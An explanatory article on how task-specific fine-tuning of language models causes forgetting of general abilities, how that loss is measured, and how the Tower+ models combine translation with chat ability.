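# Fine-tuning a language model for one task while keeping it generally capable

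## What is task-specific fine-tuning, and what can a model lose by it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it, one word or piece of a word at a time. Training sets the billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that its behaviour depends on. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. It is task-specific when the data all serve one job, such as translating between German and English. Developers do it because the model usually gets better at the job, and because a small specialised model can be cheaper to run than a large general one of similar quality.

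Fine-tuning a model on one task can harm its performance on others because it has a single set of weights. The weights that training adjusts to improve its German are also used for arithmetic, writing Python and ordinary conversation, and training on translations alone does not penalize damage to any of these. Researchers call this damage forgetting, which means that the model gets worse at something it could do before fine-tuning, whether or not it has lost the underlying knowledge. Forgetting puts at risk the model's general capabilities, meaning its knowledge, reasoning, coding, conversation and instruction following outside the target task.

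### The stages of training

The invented German sentence "Die Sitzung findet am 3. Mai 2027 statt" can illustrate every stage. A good English translation is "The meeting takes place on 3 May 2027".

In pretraining, a model is trained on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web. An English sentence and its German translation might appear in separate sets of minutes, with nothing to mark them as translations of each other. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. If the text reads "The meeting takes place" and the model gave "place" a probability of 0.5, the loss for that token is about 0.7; at a probability of 0.01 it would be 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss. The result is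 a base model, which has learned a great deal but continues text instead of answering requests. For example, when GPT-3 was asked in French for a short story about a frog travelling to ancient Greece, it produced more story-writing prompts (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

Continued pretraining keeps the same objective and changes the text. *Tower* (Alves, Pombal and colleagues, 2024) started from LLaMA-2, which had relatively little non-English text in its pretraining, and trained it on another 20 billion tokens in ten languages. Two-thirds was monolingual text, and one-third was parallel text, meaning sentences alongside their translations. *Tower+* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025), a successor meant to serve as both translator and chat assistant, used 32 billion tokens and wrote each parallel pair as an instruction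 followed by the translation. A German sentence and its English translation, for example, appear in a single run of text, which the model learns to predict token by token.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce fixed example answers. The request "Translate into English", with the German sentence, goes into the user's turn of a conversation, and the English sentence goes into the assistant's turn. Alves and colleagues counted the loss only on the answer, so their model learned to produce translations and not to produce requests. If *x* is the request, *y* the example answer and π(*y*|*x*) the probability that the model gives to that answer, the quantity to minimise is

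$$L_{SFT} = -\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(y \mid x)]$$

averaged over the dataset. The objective gives no credit for alternatives. "The meeting will be held on 3 May 2027" is just as good a translation, but pushing probability towards the example answer tends to take it away from the others. SFT data need not be all translation, even for a translator: in Tower+ it made up about 22% of 1.3 million examples, and the rest included mathematics, code and general questions. SFT on a broad range of requests turns a base model into an instruction-tuned model, one that answers in conversation.

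Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In translation, the preferred answer might be "The meeting takes place on 3 May 2027" and the rejected one the over-literal "The session finds place on 3 May 2027". For Tower+, Rei and colleagues took some pairs from the work of professional linguists, treating a linguist's corrected version as better than the original machine output. They produced others automatically, by sampling 24 candidate translations of a sentence and using a quality metric to pick the best and the worst.

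In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own answers and earns a reward for good ones. Add to the request "write dates as MM/DD/YYYY", and a short program can check whether the output contains "05/03/2027". Tower+ training included rewards of this kind. Many qualities have no such check. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of 2022, Ouyang and colleagues asked people to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings, and used its scores as the reward. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the RL objective in a form that makes the comparison with SFT easy:

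$$L_{RL} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)]$$

Here the current model generates the answer *y*, which is what "on-policy" means. The advantage, *A*, measures how good that answer was compared with the model's other answers to the same request. A poor answer has a negative *A*, so training makes it less likely.

Not every project uses every stage, and the later stages take much less computation than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues put the pretraining of GPT-3 at 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day). Supervised fine-tuning of the same model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and RL took 60. Together, these two stages used less than 2% as much computation as pretraining, but they changed the model's scores on tasks that nobody had set out to change.

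### What "generalising after fine-tuning" can mean

The phrase covers at least three different claims, and a model can satisfy one while failing another.

Keeping a model generally capable means, at a minimum, that its old abilities survive. If it could write a sorting function in Python before it was fine-tuned to translate, it should still be able to afterwards. Researchers check this by running the same tests before and after training. But Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that a lower score may reflect a failure to draw out knowledge the model still has.

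A more ambitious claim is that fine-tuning improves tasks absent from its data. When the model had met the task earlier, this is usually called backward transfer. InstructGPT's training data were over 96% English, yet it could follow some instructions in French and answer questions about code more reliably than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues did not measure this systematically, and the improvement was patchy. When asked for a story about a frog in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote one mostly in English. Alves and colleagues tested their model on grammar correction, which they had kept out of its training data. Their 13-billion-parameter model scored 15.7 on a measure of remaining edits, where lower is better, compared with 21.7 for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and 16.7 for leaving the text unchanged. This is only suggestive, because the larger LLaMA-2 was not the model they had started from, and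 the training included the related task of correcting machine translations.

A fine-tuned model may also fail to combine old and new abilities in one request. "Translate this and write the dates as MM/DD/YYYY" requires the translation skill that fine-tuning improved and an ability to follow formatting rules that the model may have had before. The model could translate well when asked only to translate, and reformat dates well in English conversation, but still fail to do both together, so testing each skill separately would not reveal the problem. For example, if it translates a German notice of a meeting on 3 May 2027 but leaves the date as 03/05/2027, American readers will think the meeting is on 5 March.

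### The Pareto frontier

If specialising costs something, a single score cannot rank the results. The table below gives four invented models with invented scores out of 100.

| Model | Translation | Chat | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | none |
| B | 86 | 60 | none |
| C | 84 | 45 | B |
| D | 75 | 70 | none |

One model dominates another if it scores at least as high on both measures and strictly higher on at least one. B beats C on both translation and chat, so anyone who cares only about these two scores has no reason to choose C. The remaining models form the Pareto frontier, where switching from one model to another raises one score and lowers the other. A model off the frontier can have a higher average than a model on it. C averages 64.5 and A only 55, but A is on the frontier and C is not, because no other model in the table translates as well as A.

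The frontier depends on which models are compared. Removing B puts C back on the frontier, and adding a model that scores 91 and 75 takes all four current models off it. Choosing between models on the frontier still depends on how much chat quality a buyer would give up for a point of translation quality. Real scores are also noisy, so a lead of half a point on one test set is weak evidence that one model dominates another.

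The same device can compare training methods. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models under different settings, plotted performance on the new task against performance on earlier ones, and drew a separate frontier for SFT and for RL. This is fairer than comparing one run of each, since a badly chosen setting can make either method look destructive. (Their "base" language model was in fact an instruction-tuned one, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct. Usage varies between studies, and it matters, because an instruction-tuned starting point has more conversational ability to lose.)

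### The usual measures

A few tests recur throughout the research. The first three below measure general capabilities and the rest measure translation.

- **IFEval** tests instruction following. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wrote 541 prompts around 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas.
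- **Arena-Hard** tests open-ended chat. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected 500 difficult prompts from real users; another language model judges each answer against that of a fixed baseline model, and the score is the win rate.
- **MMLU** tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*.
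- **COMET** is a learned metric. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, trained a model to predict human quality judgements from the source sentence, the machine translation and a reference translation by a person. Higher is better.
- **XCOMET**, from Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, gives a sentence score and also marks the stretches of text that contain errors. Higher is better.
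- **MetricX** is a family of learned metrics from Google, on which lower is better.
- **Human error annotation** has people mark the errors in a translation; the MQM scheme, as *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) explains, categorises errors and weights them by type.

An Arena-Hard win rate means little without the names of the baseline and the judge, so win rates from different papers may not be comparable. A learned translation metric is a model of human judgement, and a translation system can learn to exploit it. Alves and colleagues found that ALMA-R, a rival translation model, trailed theirs by over seven points on a simple character-overlap measure when translating out of English, while learned metrics showed no such gap. They suspected the cause was ALMA-R's training, which had favoured translations that XCOMET and a relative of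 COMET scored highly.

### From catastrophic interference to the alignment tax

Forgetting was a known problem long before language models. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen thoroughly trained a small network on the 17 addition facts involving one (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9), then trained it on the 17 facts involving two. French (1999) reports in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that accuracy on the old facts fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the new ones, to 1% after five more, and to zero by 15 trials. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one forget the first list much more gradually. McCloskey and Cohen called the effect catastrophic interference, and the suspected cause was the shared set of weights that also lets networks generalise. Later experiments found that some networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could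 relearn it very quickly. McRae and Hetherington also found that interference disappeared if the network had first trained on random samples from a domain with plenty of internal structure. Language is such a domain, and pretraining supplies a vast number of samples, which is one reason to expect milder losses in a modern model than in the 1989 network.

Milder losses can still be large, as OpenAI found with InstructGPT in 2022. People preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time, but RL on human preferences had lowered scores on several standard tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". One of these tests was French-to-English translation, scored with BLEU, an older metric that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 39.93 and the model after RL scored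 26.58. Mixing updates on the original pretraining text into the RL raised the score to 36.76, with little change in how much people liked the answers. Much of the loss therefore depended on how the model was trained. Harmon and colleagues later compared answers question by question before and after training, and found far less forgetting in widely used pipelines than earlier research had led them to expect.

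## How much general ability is lost, and how is the loss measured?

When Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model into a chat assistant, the model's average score across a broad set of tests hardly changed. Harmon and colleagues compared the answers question by question and found that, after correcting for guessing, about 11% of the questions had gone from right to wrong and another 11% from wrong to right. The gains offset the losses, so the average score didn't show that the model had lost any ability.

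The cancellation matters because learning one fact, such as the name of a US president, does not make up for forgetting another. Someone who uses a model for one kind of legal or medical query could find it has become unreliable, even though its overall score has not changed.

### Counting the answers that change

The method needs the same *N* questions before and after training. Let $a_i^{pre}$ be 1 if the model answers question *i* correctly before training and 0 if it does not, and let $a_i^{post}$ be the same for the trained model. Forgetting, *F*, is the share of questions that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer, *BT*, is the share that go from wrong to right:

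$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_i^{pre}=1 \wedge a_i^{post}=0\} \qquad BT = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_i^{pre}=0 \wedge a_i^{post}=1\}$$

The fall in accuracy is *F* minus *BT*. An ordinary before-and-after comparison gives only this difference.

Most tests of knowledge are multiple-choice, so some of the changes are luck. A model might guess a right answer before training and guess wrongly afterwards without having forgotten anything. Harmon and colleagues estimate how often this happens by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks evenly among the *k* options. On four-option questions such a model makes three wrong guesses for every lucky one. If its accuracy is $\bar a$, all of its errors are wrong guesses, and the share of questions it gets right by luck is $(1-\bar a)/(k-1)$. The expected forgetting from chance is that share multiplied by the error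 rate after training:

$$F_{chance} = \frac{1-\bar a^{pre}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a^{post}) \qquad F_{true} = \max(F - F_{chance},\, 0)$$

Suppose that accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, and that raw forgetting is 10%. Before training the model got 20% of the questions wrong, so it got about 6.7% right by luck. Multiplying 6.7% by the later error rate of 30% gives 2%, which leaves 8% as forgetting beyond chance. (Harmon and colleagues put the answer at "about 6%", both in their October 2025 preprint and in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026, but their formula gives 8%.)

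Raw forgetting of 10% is the least that could produce this fall from 80% to 70%, because it means that no wrong answer became right. If 25% of the questions had gone from right to wrong and 15% from wrong to right, accuracy would have fallen by the same amount. The correction is 2 points for both measures, so corrected forgetting would have been 23% and corrected backward transfer 13%.

These figures are shares of all the questions, including those that the model never knew. A model that knows little has little to forget, so Harmon and colleagues also report a ceiling, which is the share of questions that the model truly knew beforehand:

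$$F_{max} = \max\left(\frac{k\,\bar a^{pre}-1}{k-1},\, 0\right)$$

In the example the ceiling is 73.3%, so the model lost about 11% of what it had known.

The correction probably removes too little. It assumes that a lucky guess before training is followed by an error only at the model's average error rate, but the model is most likely to guess after training on the same questions it guessed on before. Suppose a model scores 80% on a four-choice test before and after training, and knows the same answers each time. It guesses on 26.7% of the questions. If it guesses afresh each time, it will go from right to wrong on 26.7% × ¼ × ¾, or 5%, of all questions. The formula subtracts only 1.3%, so 3.7% still looks like forgetting even though the model has forgotten nothing.

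Real models do not make a new guess every time, so the error should usually be smaller. Harmon and colleagues also recalculated forgetting using only questions on which two runs of the model agreed, both before and after training. The results correlated closely with the corrected figures. Even so, a total of 3% or 4% might contain substantial noise.

### Losses in widely used models

Harmon and colleagues applied the method to nearly 30 combinations of starting model and training. They used 12 public benchmarks, divided into almost 100 subjects, and added six sets of free-response maths problems for the conference version. They ran each test at least three times. They call forgetting low if it is below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%.

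The table shows some of their totals, as percentages of the questions after correcting for guessing. Forgetting can't exceed the "known before" figure.

| Training | Resulting model | Known before | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain continued pretraining | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 60.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 74.6 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 60.4 | 12.9 | 6.3 |
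| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B | 58.6 | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-Instruct 32B | 72.3 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| | Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 54.5 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | QwQ 32B | 72.3 | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| | R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 54.5 | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B | 50.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1 7B | 62.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
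| | LIMO 32B | 74.3 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, much data | INTELLECT-2 32B | 79.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| | OpenThinker2 32B | 74.3 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| | OpenThinker 7B | 62.0 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 62.4 | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| | OpenMath2 8B | 54.5 | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Alibaba made its Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math models by domain continued pretraining, which meant training general Qwen2.5 base models on much more text about programming or mathematics. The coding models forgot the answers to between 6.4% and 8.0% of the test questions and gained slightly fewer than they lost. Those totals barely change with model size, but larger models know more to begin with, so the share of prior knowledge forgotten fell from about 13% at 3 billion parameters to 9% at 32 billion. The maths model lost more, especially in liberal arts subjects such as history and law,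 where it forgot 20.0% and gained 1.6%. It also lost more than it gained on the maths questions, which is odd for a model trained on maths and suggests that the tests measured something besides mathematical ability.

After instruction tuning, most models showed 7% to 11% forgetting and a similar amount of improvement. The gains were largest in maths, at 16% to 19% for the general Qwen2.5 models on multiple-choice questions. Harmon and colleagues think much of the improvement came from making existing knowledge easier to draw out, since a base model often needs a carefully written prompt to answer a question properly.

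The worst losses were in the categories that Harmon and colleagues call culture and knowledge, where Llama 3.1 forgot 25.3% and 20.6% respectively. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the culture category consists of only two tasks, one about sport and one about recommending films, and the knowledge category includes counting objects. Harmon and colleagues also gave base models a few worked examples to show the format, but gave instruction-tuned models only instructions, so some of the loss may come from removing the examples.

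**Reasoning training from a base model.** Here developers train a model to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Four of the five models forgot less than 10% overall and gained at least 10%. On free-response maths problems, their backward transfer was around 50%, so about half of all the problems went from wrong to right. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the backward transfer in this group to better instruction following. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which lost over 40% of its starting model's knowledge. The researchers read its answers and found that it often ignored the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages.

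**Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model.** Losses were small with small datasets. The s1.1 models lost 7.7% at 7 billion parameters and 3.9% at 32 billion, and their gains were mostly in free-response maths. With large datasets the results varied widely. INTELLECT-2 lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%, probably because the training had hardly changed it; it improved very little even on the maths it was trained for. Its figures are therefore a useful indication of how much noise to expect in a strong model. OpenMath2, trained on a large set of maths problems, lost 28.8%, more than half of its starting model's knowledge. Harmon and colleagues group OpenMath2 with models trained from an instruction-tuned one, but its starting scores in their tables match the Llama 3.1 base model, so a change of prompt may have contributed to this figure too.

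When they regrouped the reasoning models by training data, those trained only on maths or code generally forgot more and gained less than those trained on a mixture of subjects. Models trained on small datasets forgot little, but among those trained on large datasets, the amount of data was a poor predictor of forgetting. The comparison also showed no systematic difference between SFT and RL, though controlled experiments can test this better. Breadth of data is a plausible reason why the models trained on mixed subjects did better, but these comparisons cannot isolate its effect because the finished models differ in size, starting point and data all at once.

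### Averaging the old and new weights

If training has damaged a model, one cheap remedy is to blend it with the model it came from. This is model merging, and it needs neither the original data nor any more training. In the simplest version, each weight in the merged model is an average of the old and new values:

$$\theta_{merged} = \alpha\,\theta_{pre} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{post}$$

Here θ stands for the weights, and α sets how much of the original model to keep. Harmon and colleagues tried this method and a related one on three 7-billion-parameter models and found that it did not reliably reduce forgetting.

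OpenThinker was the case where merging had mild success. A merge that kept 80% of the original weights forgot 3.6% and gained 4.6% compared with the original instruction-tuned model. Compared with OpenThinker itself, it forgot 6.6% and gained 12.1%, but on maths it forgot slightly more than it gained, so the merge lost some of the ability that the reasoning training was meant to add.

The other two merges went badly. Forgetting was between about 6% and 15% for blends of Qwen2.5-Coder with its base model, depending on the blend and which parent it was compared with. It was between 26% and 34% for blends of OpenThinker3 with its instruction-tuned parent, and many of those blends' answers repeated the same words or numbers without reaching a conclusion.

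The likely reason is how far the weights had moved. Harmon and colleagues found that the change in the weights was 1.8% of the size of the original weights for OpenThinker, about 20% for OpenThinker3, and 87% for Qwen2.5-Coder. A point halfway between two very different models may not be a working model. Three cases are too few to establish where the limit lies, and other researchers often merge eight or more models rather than two, which may work better.

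### Larger losses from narrow fine-tuning

Apart from a few outliers, these losses are modest. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) found much larger ones in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They compared each of 19 fine-tuned models with the instruction-tuned model it came from. Eight had been fine-tuned on maths, eight on coding and three on estimating the nutritional content of meals. Scores on general capabilities fell by 33.2 points on average.

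Fine-tuning raised the share of problems the maths models solved in a 2024 US competition from 11.3% to 56.0%, and the coding models' score on a programming benchmark from 20.1% to 55.5%. The next table shows how scores changed on everything else Tang and colleagues measured, averaged over the models in each group.

| Fine-tuned for | What the test scored | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 71.3 | 52.7 |
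| Maths | Following format rules while solving maths | 50.1 | 21.3 |
| Maths | Writing the word "answer" in the right language | 90.6 | 50.2 |
| Coding | Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| Coding | Including exactly three comment lines in a program | 31.5 | 19.1 |
| Coding | Reading comprehension in English | 86.1 | 62.5 |
| Coding | Reading comprehension in French | 81.0 | 66.2 |
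| Coding | Answering questions in a conversation | 95.9 | 62.2 |
| Coding | Reasoning about plans and actions | 77.0 | 65.9 |
| Nutrition | Replying in the language of the meal description | 77.3 | 1.9 |
| Nutrition | Recognising that the input is not about food | 98.8 | 22.6 |

The two nutrition results raise the average a lot; without them, the mean fall is 23.7 points. Tang and colleagues trained the nutrition models themselves, with ten passes over 40,000 English meal descriptions. Afterwards, the models estimated the carbohydrates in inputs unrelated to food, such as "Hello, world!", even though they were prompted to point out irrelevant inputs. In effect, they had learned to treat every input as a meal and to always reply in English, which fit all their training data.

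Luo and colleagues (2023) also found larger losses than Harmon and colleagues later did. They fine-tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters on a sequence of tasks. According to Harmon and colleagues' summary, scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, fell by about 10%. Larger models also forgot more, but in Harmon and colleagues' own study they usually forgot less. The increase in forgetting with size may be specific to small models or to training on one task after another, which lets the damage accumulate.

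Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning models lose general ability. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues found that open reasoning models had become worse at core capabilities, including perception in models that also take images. They warn that prolonged RL on problems with checkable answers can cause forgetting if nothing keeps the model close to its starting point.

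### Why the estimates differ so much

Some of the gap comes from the breadth of the training data. Companies train general assistants on many kinds of request, which exercises a wider range of abilities than a dataset made entirely of meal descriptions or programming problems. The models in Harmon and colleagues' study with the narrowest data, such as OpenMath2 and the Nemotron coding models, also had some of the largest losses, and they are much more like the models Tang and colleagues tested.

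Harmon and colleagues deliberately picked widely used training pipelines, including those behind the official chat versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. A company is unlikely to release an assistant that has obviously become worse at general conversation, so a sample of popular releases will tend to leave out the failures. Someone fine-tuning a model on their own narrow dataset should not expect to do as well by default.

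But the choice of models cannot be the whole explanation, because several of the same models appear in both studies. Harmon and colleagues measured forgetting of between 2.6% and 3.9% in LIMO, s1.1 32B and OpenThinker2 32B. These three are also among Tang and colleagues' eight maths models, whose average IFEval score fell by nearly 19 points. That average does not show how much each of the three contributed, but the contrast suggests the two groups were measuring different things.

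The two studies mostly measured different abilities. Harmon and colleagues tested whether a model could still pick the right answer to questions on subjects such as science, history and logic. Most of Tang and colleagues' tests checked whether it still followed instructions. A model can know the causes of the First World War and still ignore a request to describe them in lowercase letters. Tang and colleagues used the multilingual maths test to check whether the model wrote the word for "answer" in the language of the question, so the fall from 90.6 to 50.2 does not show whether its sums were correct.

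The difference in counting methods does not explain the gap, and may hide some of it. Tang and colleagues report the net change in each score, so gains cancel losses. Harmon and colleagues count only the questions that went from right to wrong. By that method, before any correction for guessing, the losses Tang and colleagues found would have been at least as large.

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tested the wider definition in *CapTrack*, a framework that counts any harmful and systematic change in what a model can do, what it does by default and how reliably it carries out a task. Across models of up to 80 billion parameters, they found that the changes went beyond lost factual knowledge and were particularly strong in robustness and default behaviour. Fine-tuning on instructions caused the largest changes, while preference optimisation caused smaller ones and sometimes restored part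 of what had been lost. If this is right, tests of knowledge alone will tend to understate the harm from fine-tuning, and a developer who wants a dependable assistant has at least as much reason to worry about robustness and default behaviour as about knowledge.

### When the wrong format looks like forgetting

Even a test of knowledge depends on the model answering in the expected form. In a multiple-choice test, a program usually searches the output for a letter and compares it with the answer key. If the correct option is "B) 42" and the model writes "42", the program may find no letter and mark the answer wrong. If the model wrote "B" before fine-tuning, the change counts as forgetting, although both answers were right.

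Specialised models are especially prone to answering test questions in the wrong format. Harmon and colleagues found that when the options were numbers, some models trained on code gave the number instead of the letter. Others wrote a short Python program that stored the correct answer in a variable and printed it. One coding model might respond to a question about who was president with an answer followed by code, which made its final answer hard to extract automatically.

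The prompt affects how much ability a model appears to have lost. Harmon and colleagues first tested the domain-pretrained models with the same chat-style prompts they used for instruction-tuned models, and the models appeared to have forgotten a great deal. Much of this loss disappeared when the prompt contained a few worked examples instead. The weights were the same in both tests, so the difference came entirely from the prompts.

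They also replaced the letter-searching program with another language model that extracted the answer from each response. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct then looked like less of an outlier, but the overall trends stayed the same. This is fairly good evidence that formatting explains some of the extreme results but not the general pattern. However, the extracting model was also given the correct answer, which might have made it more likely to interpret ambiguous responses as correct.

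In the other study, Tang and colleagues had a language model judge whether each answer in the reading and conversation tests was correct, so an unusual layout should not have lowered scores much. Scores still fell by between 15 and 34 points. The nutrition tests used a cruder method, in which a program looked for English phrases such as "contribute about" and treated them as a sign that the model had replied in English or invented a meal. A reply in English that avoided those phrases would have passed.

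Whether a formatting failure should count as a loss depends on what the model is for. If the model answers "42" instead of giving the letter of the correct option, a person can still understand it, but software that needs a letter can't use the answer, so the fine-tuned model has become worse for the software's owner. A formatting failure does not show that the model has lost the knowledge, which takes a different kind of experiment to establish.

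Scoring content and format separately is therefore more informative. *Learn More, Forget Less* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this on a multiple-choice test in Chinese, reporting both a fine-tuned model's accuracy and whether it followed the instruction to choose a single option. If both scores fall, format errors are an obvious possible cause of the lower accuracy. If the model still chooses one option every time but chooses the wrong one more often, a badly written answer-checker did not cause the drop.

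## Can one model be both a translation system and a chat assistant?

By early 2025, researchers had turned several open models into strong translators, but some of these models could do almost nothing else. Rei and colleagues tested three of them while developing Tower+, their combined translator and chat assistant. The three were ALMA-R and GemmaX, which came from other research groups, and Tower-v2, the direct predecessor of Tower+. Tower-v2, which Rei, Pombal and colleagues (2024) described in *Tower v2*, had come first in 8 of 11 language pairs at WMT 2024, the main annual machine translation competition. The table also includes Gemma 2 9B, a general chat model from Google.

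| Model | Parameters | Chat (M-ArenaHard) | Instructions (IFEval) | Translation (XCOMET) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA-R | 13B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 81.0 |
| GemmaX | 9B | 0.02 | 0.2 | 84.3 |
| Tower-v2 | 70B | 4.0 | 51.2 | 86.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 13.4 | 66.9 | 81.9 |

M-ArenaHard is a multilingual version of the Arena-Hard chat test, with prompts in English, German, Spanish, Chinese and Russian. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B compares each answer with one from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, so a score of 50 means that the model's answers were rated about as good as Qwen's. The translation scores come from WMT24++, an enlarged version of the competition's 2024 test, and cover translation from English into seven languages with plenty of training text.

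GemmaX translated better than Gemma 2 9B but lost nearly every chat comparison and followed almost none of the instructions in IFEval. These results don't prove that translation training destroyed its ability to chat, because a translator that starts as a base model may never have learned to hold a conversation.

The narrow training also caused problems with translation. ALMA-R and GemmaX could not translate when the prompt included rules for the translation, so Rei and colleagues had to delete the rules. The two models also often stopped after the first or second paragraph if the source text contained line breaks. Commercial customers often want a translator to use their glossary or leave the code in a web page unchanged, so a model that can't follow such rules is of limited use to them.

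### The Tower+ recipe

Rei and colleagues, most of them at the translation company Unbabel, built Tower+ in three sizes. They built the models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters on Gemma 2 and the one with 72 billion on Qwen 2.5. They always started from the base model, not the version Google or Alibaba had already trained to chat.

The first stage of specialisation was continued pretraining on 32 billion tokens in 27 languages and dialects. About 66% was monolingual text and 33% was parallel text. The original Tower models had used a similar split, and *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* reports that including parallel text had worked better for them than monolingual text alone, especially when translating out of English. The remaining 1%, about 320 million tokens, was new. It was web text chosen to resemble good instructions and answers,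 and was included to protect general abilities during this stage.

The Tower+ team next merged the resulting model with its base model. They found that this could improve general performance with little effect on translation, though they give no figures. Harmon and colleagues had less success with merging, but they merged finished models. Tower+ still had three stages of training left, which might have repaired any damage from the merge.

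About 22% of the 1.3 million SFT examples were devoted to translation, including translating whole documents, switching between formal and informal style, removing personal information before translation, and correcting machine translations. Most of the other examples were requests from public datasets. The developers used Llama 3.3 to rate each request from 1 to 5 for how much reasoning it needed and how clear it was, and discarded most that scored below 4 on either scale.

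The general answers came largely from other language models. For each request, Rei and colleagues took the original answer and added new ones from DeepSeek V3, Qwen 2.5 72B, Tülu 3 and Llama 3.3, then among the best open models. A reward model scored all the answers, and Tower+ learned to reproduce the highest-scoring one.

The Tower+ developers used weighted preference optimisation (WPO), which gives more weight to pairs of answers that the model itself would be likely to write. The training data combined the translation pairs from linguists and quality metrics with pairs of answers from six other models and from Tower+ itself. The developers also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), a more common method without these weights, but it barely improved translation.

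Several candidate reward models for this stage were built on Gemma 2, and Rei and colleagues noticed that these tended to overrate answers from Gemma 2 27B. They switched to a reward model built on Llama, which did not seem to overrate Llama's answers.

### How a program checks a translation

The last stage was RL with rewards that a program can check. Much of the data came from a public Tülu 3 dataset of maths problems and requests similar to those in IFEval. Rei and colleagues added their own translation tasks, based on 28 kinds of change a customer might ask for, such as reformatting phone numbers, units or dates. Each specific change came with a regular expression, a text pattern that a program can search for.

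Llama 3.3 wrote the source texts, along with one to four instructions for each. One sentence about a tax reform bill contained the dates "January 10th, 2024" and "February 20, 2025", and the instruction was to convert dates to MM/DD/YYYY. Llama 3.3 then checked that the source didn't already follow the instruction. An earlier Tower model translated the sentence, and other models applied the instruction to the translation. To make sure the task was possible, the developers kept the example only if the result matched the pattern and an automatic metric rated the translation highly.

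During RL, Tower+ wrote its own translation and earned a reward if the output matched the pattern:

```
\b(0[1-9]|1[0-2])/(0[1-9]|[12]\d|3[01])/\d{4}\b
```

This matches a month from 01 to 12, a slash, a day from 01 to 31, another slash and a four-digit year. "01/10/2024" passes, and "10 January 2024" fails. But the pattern checks only the date's format, so a translation that wrongly gives 3 May 2027 as 03/05/2027 also passes. A program that looks for a single match would also accept a translation of the tax sentence in which only one of the two dates had changed format.

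In a second new task, the model compared two translations, explained its assessment and chose the better one. It received a reward if its choice agreed with the preference data from the previous stage.

### Results

The next table compares the two larger Tower+ models with other models that Rei and colleagues tested for their June 2025 preprint. The last column averages translation quality over 24 languages and regional variants, including less widely used ones such as Icelandic.

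| Model | Chat | Instructions (IFEval) | Translation, 7 languages | Translation, 24 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower+ 9B | 33.5 | 83.8 | 86.3 | 84.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.4 | 66.9 | 81.9 | 76.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22.8 | 66.6 | 83.7 | 80.2 |
| Tower+ 72B | 54.5 | 89.0 | 86.7 | 83.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 50.0 | 88.4 | 84.7 | 76.6 |
| Tower-v2 70B | 4.0 | 51.2 | 86.4 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 61.2 | 85.2 | 86.7 | 85.2 |

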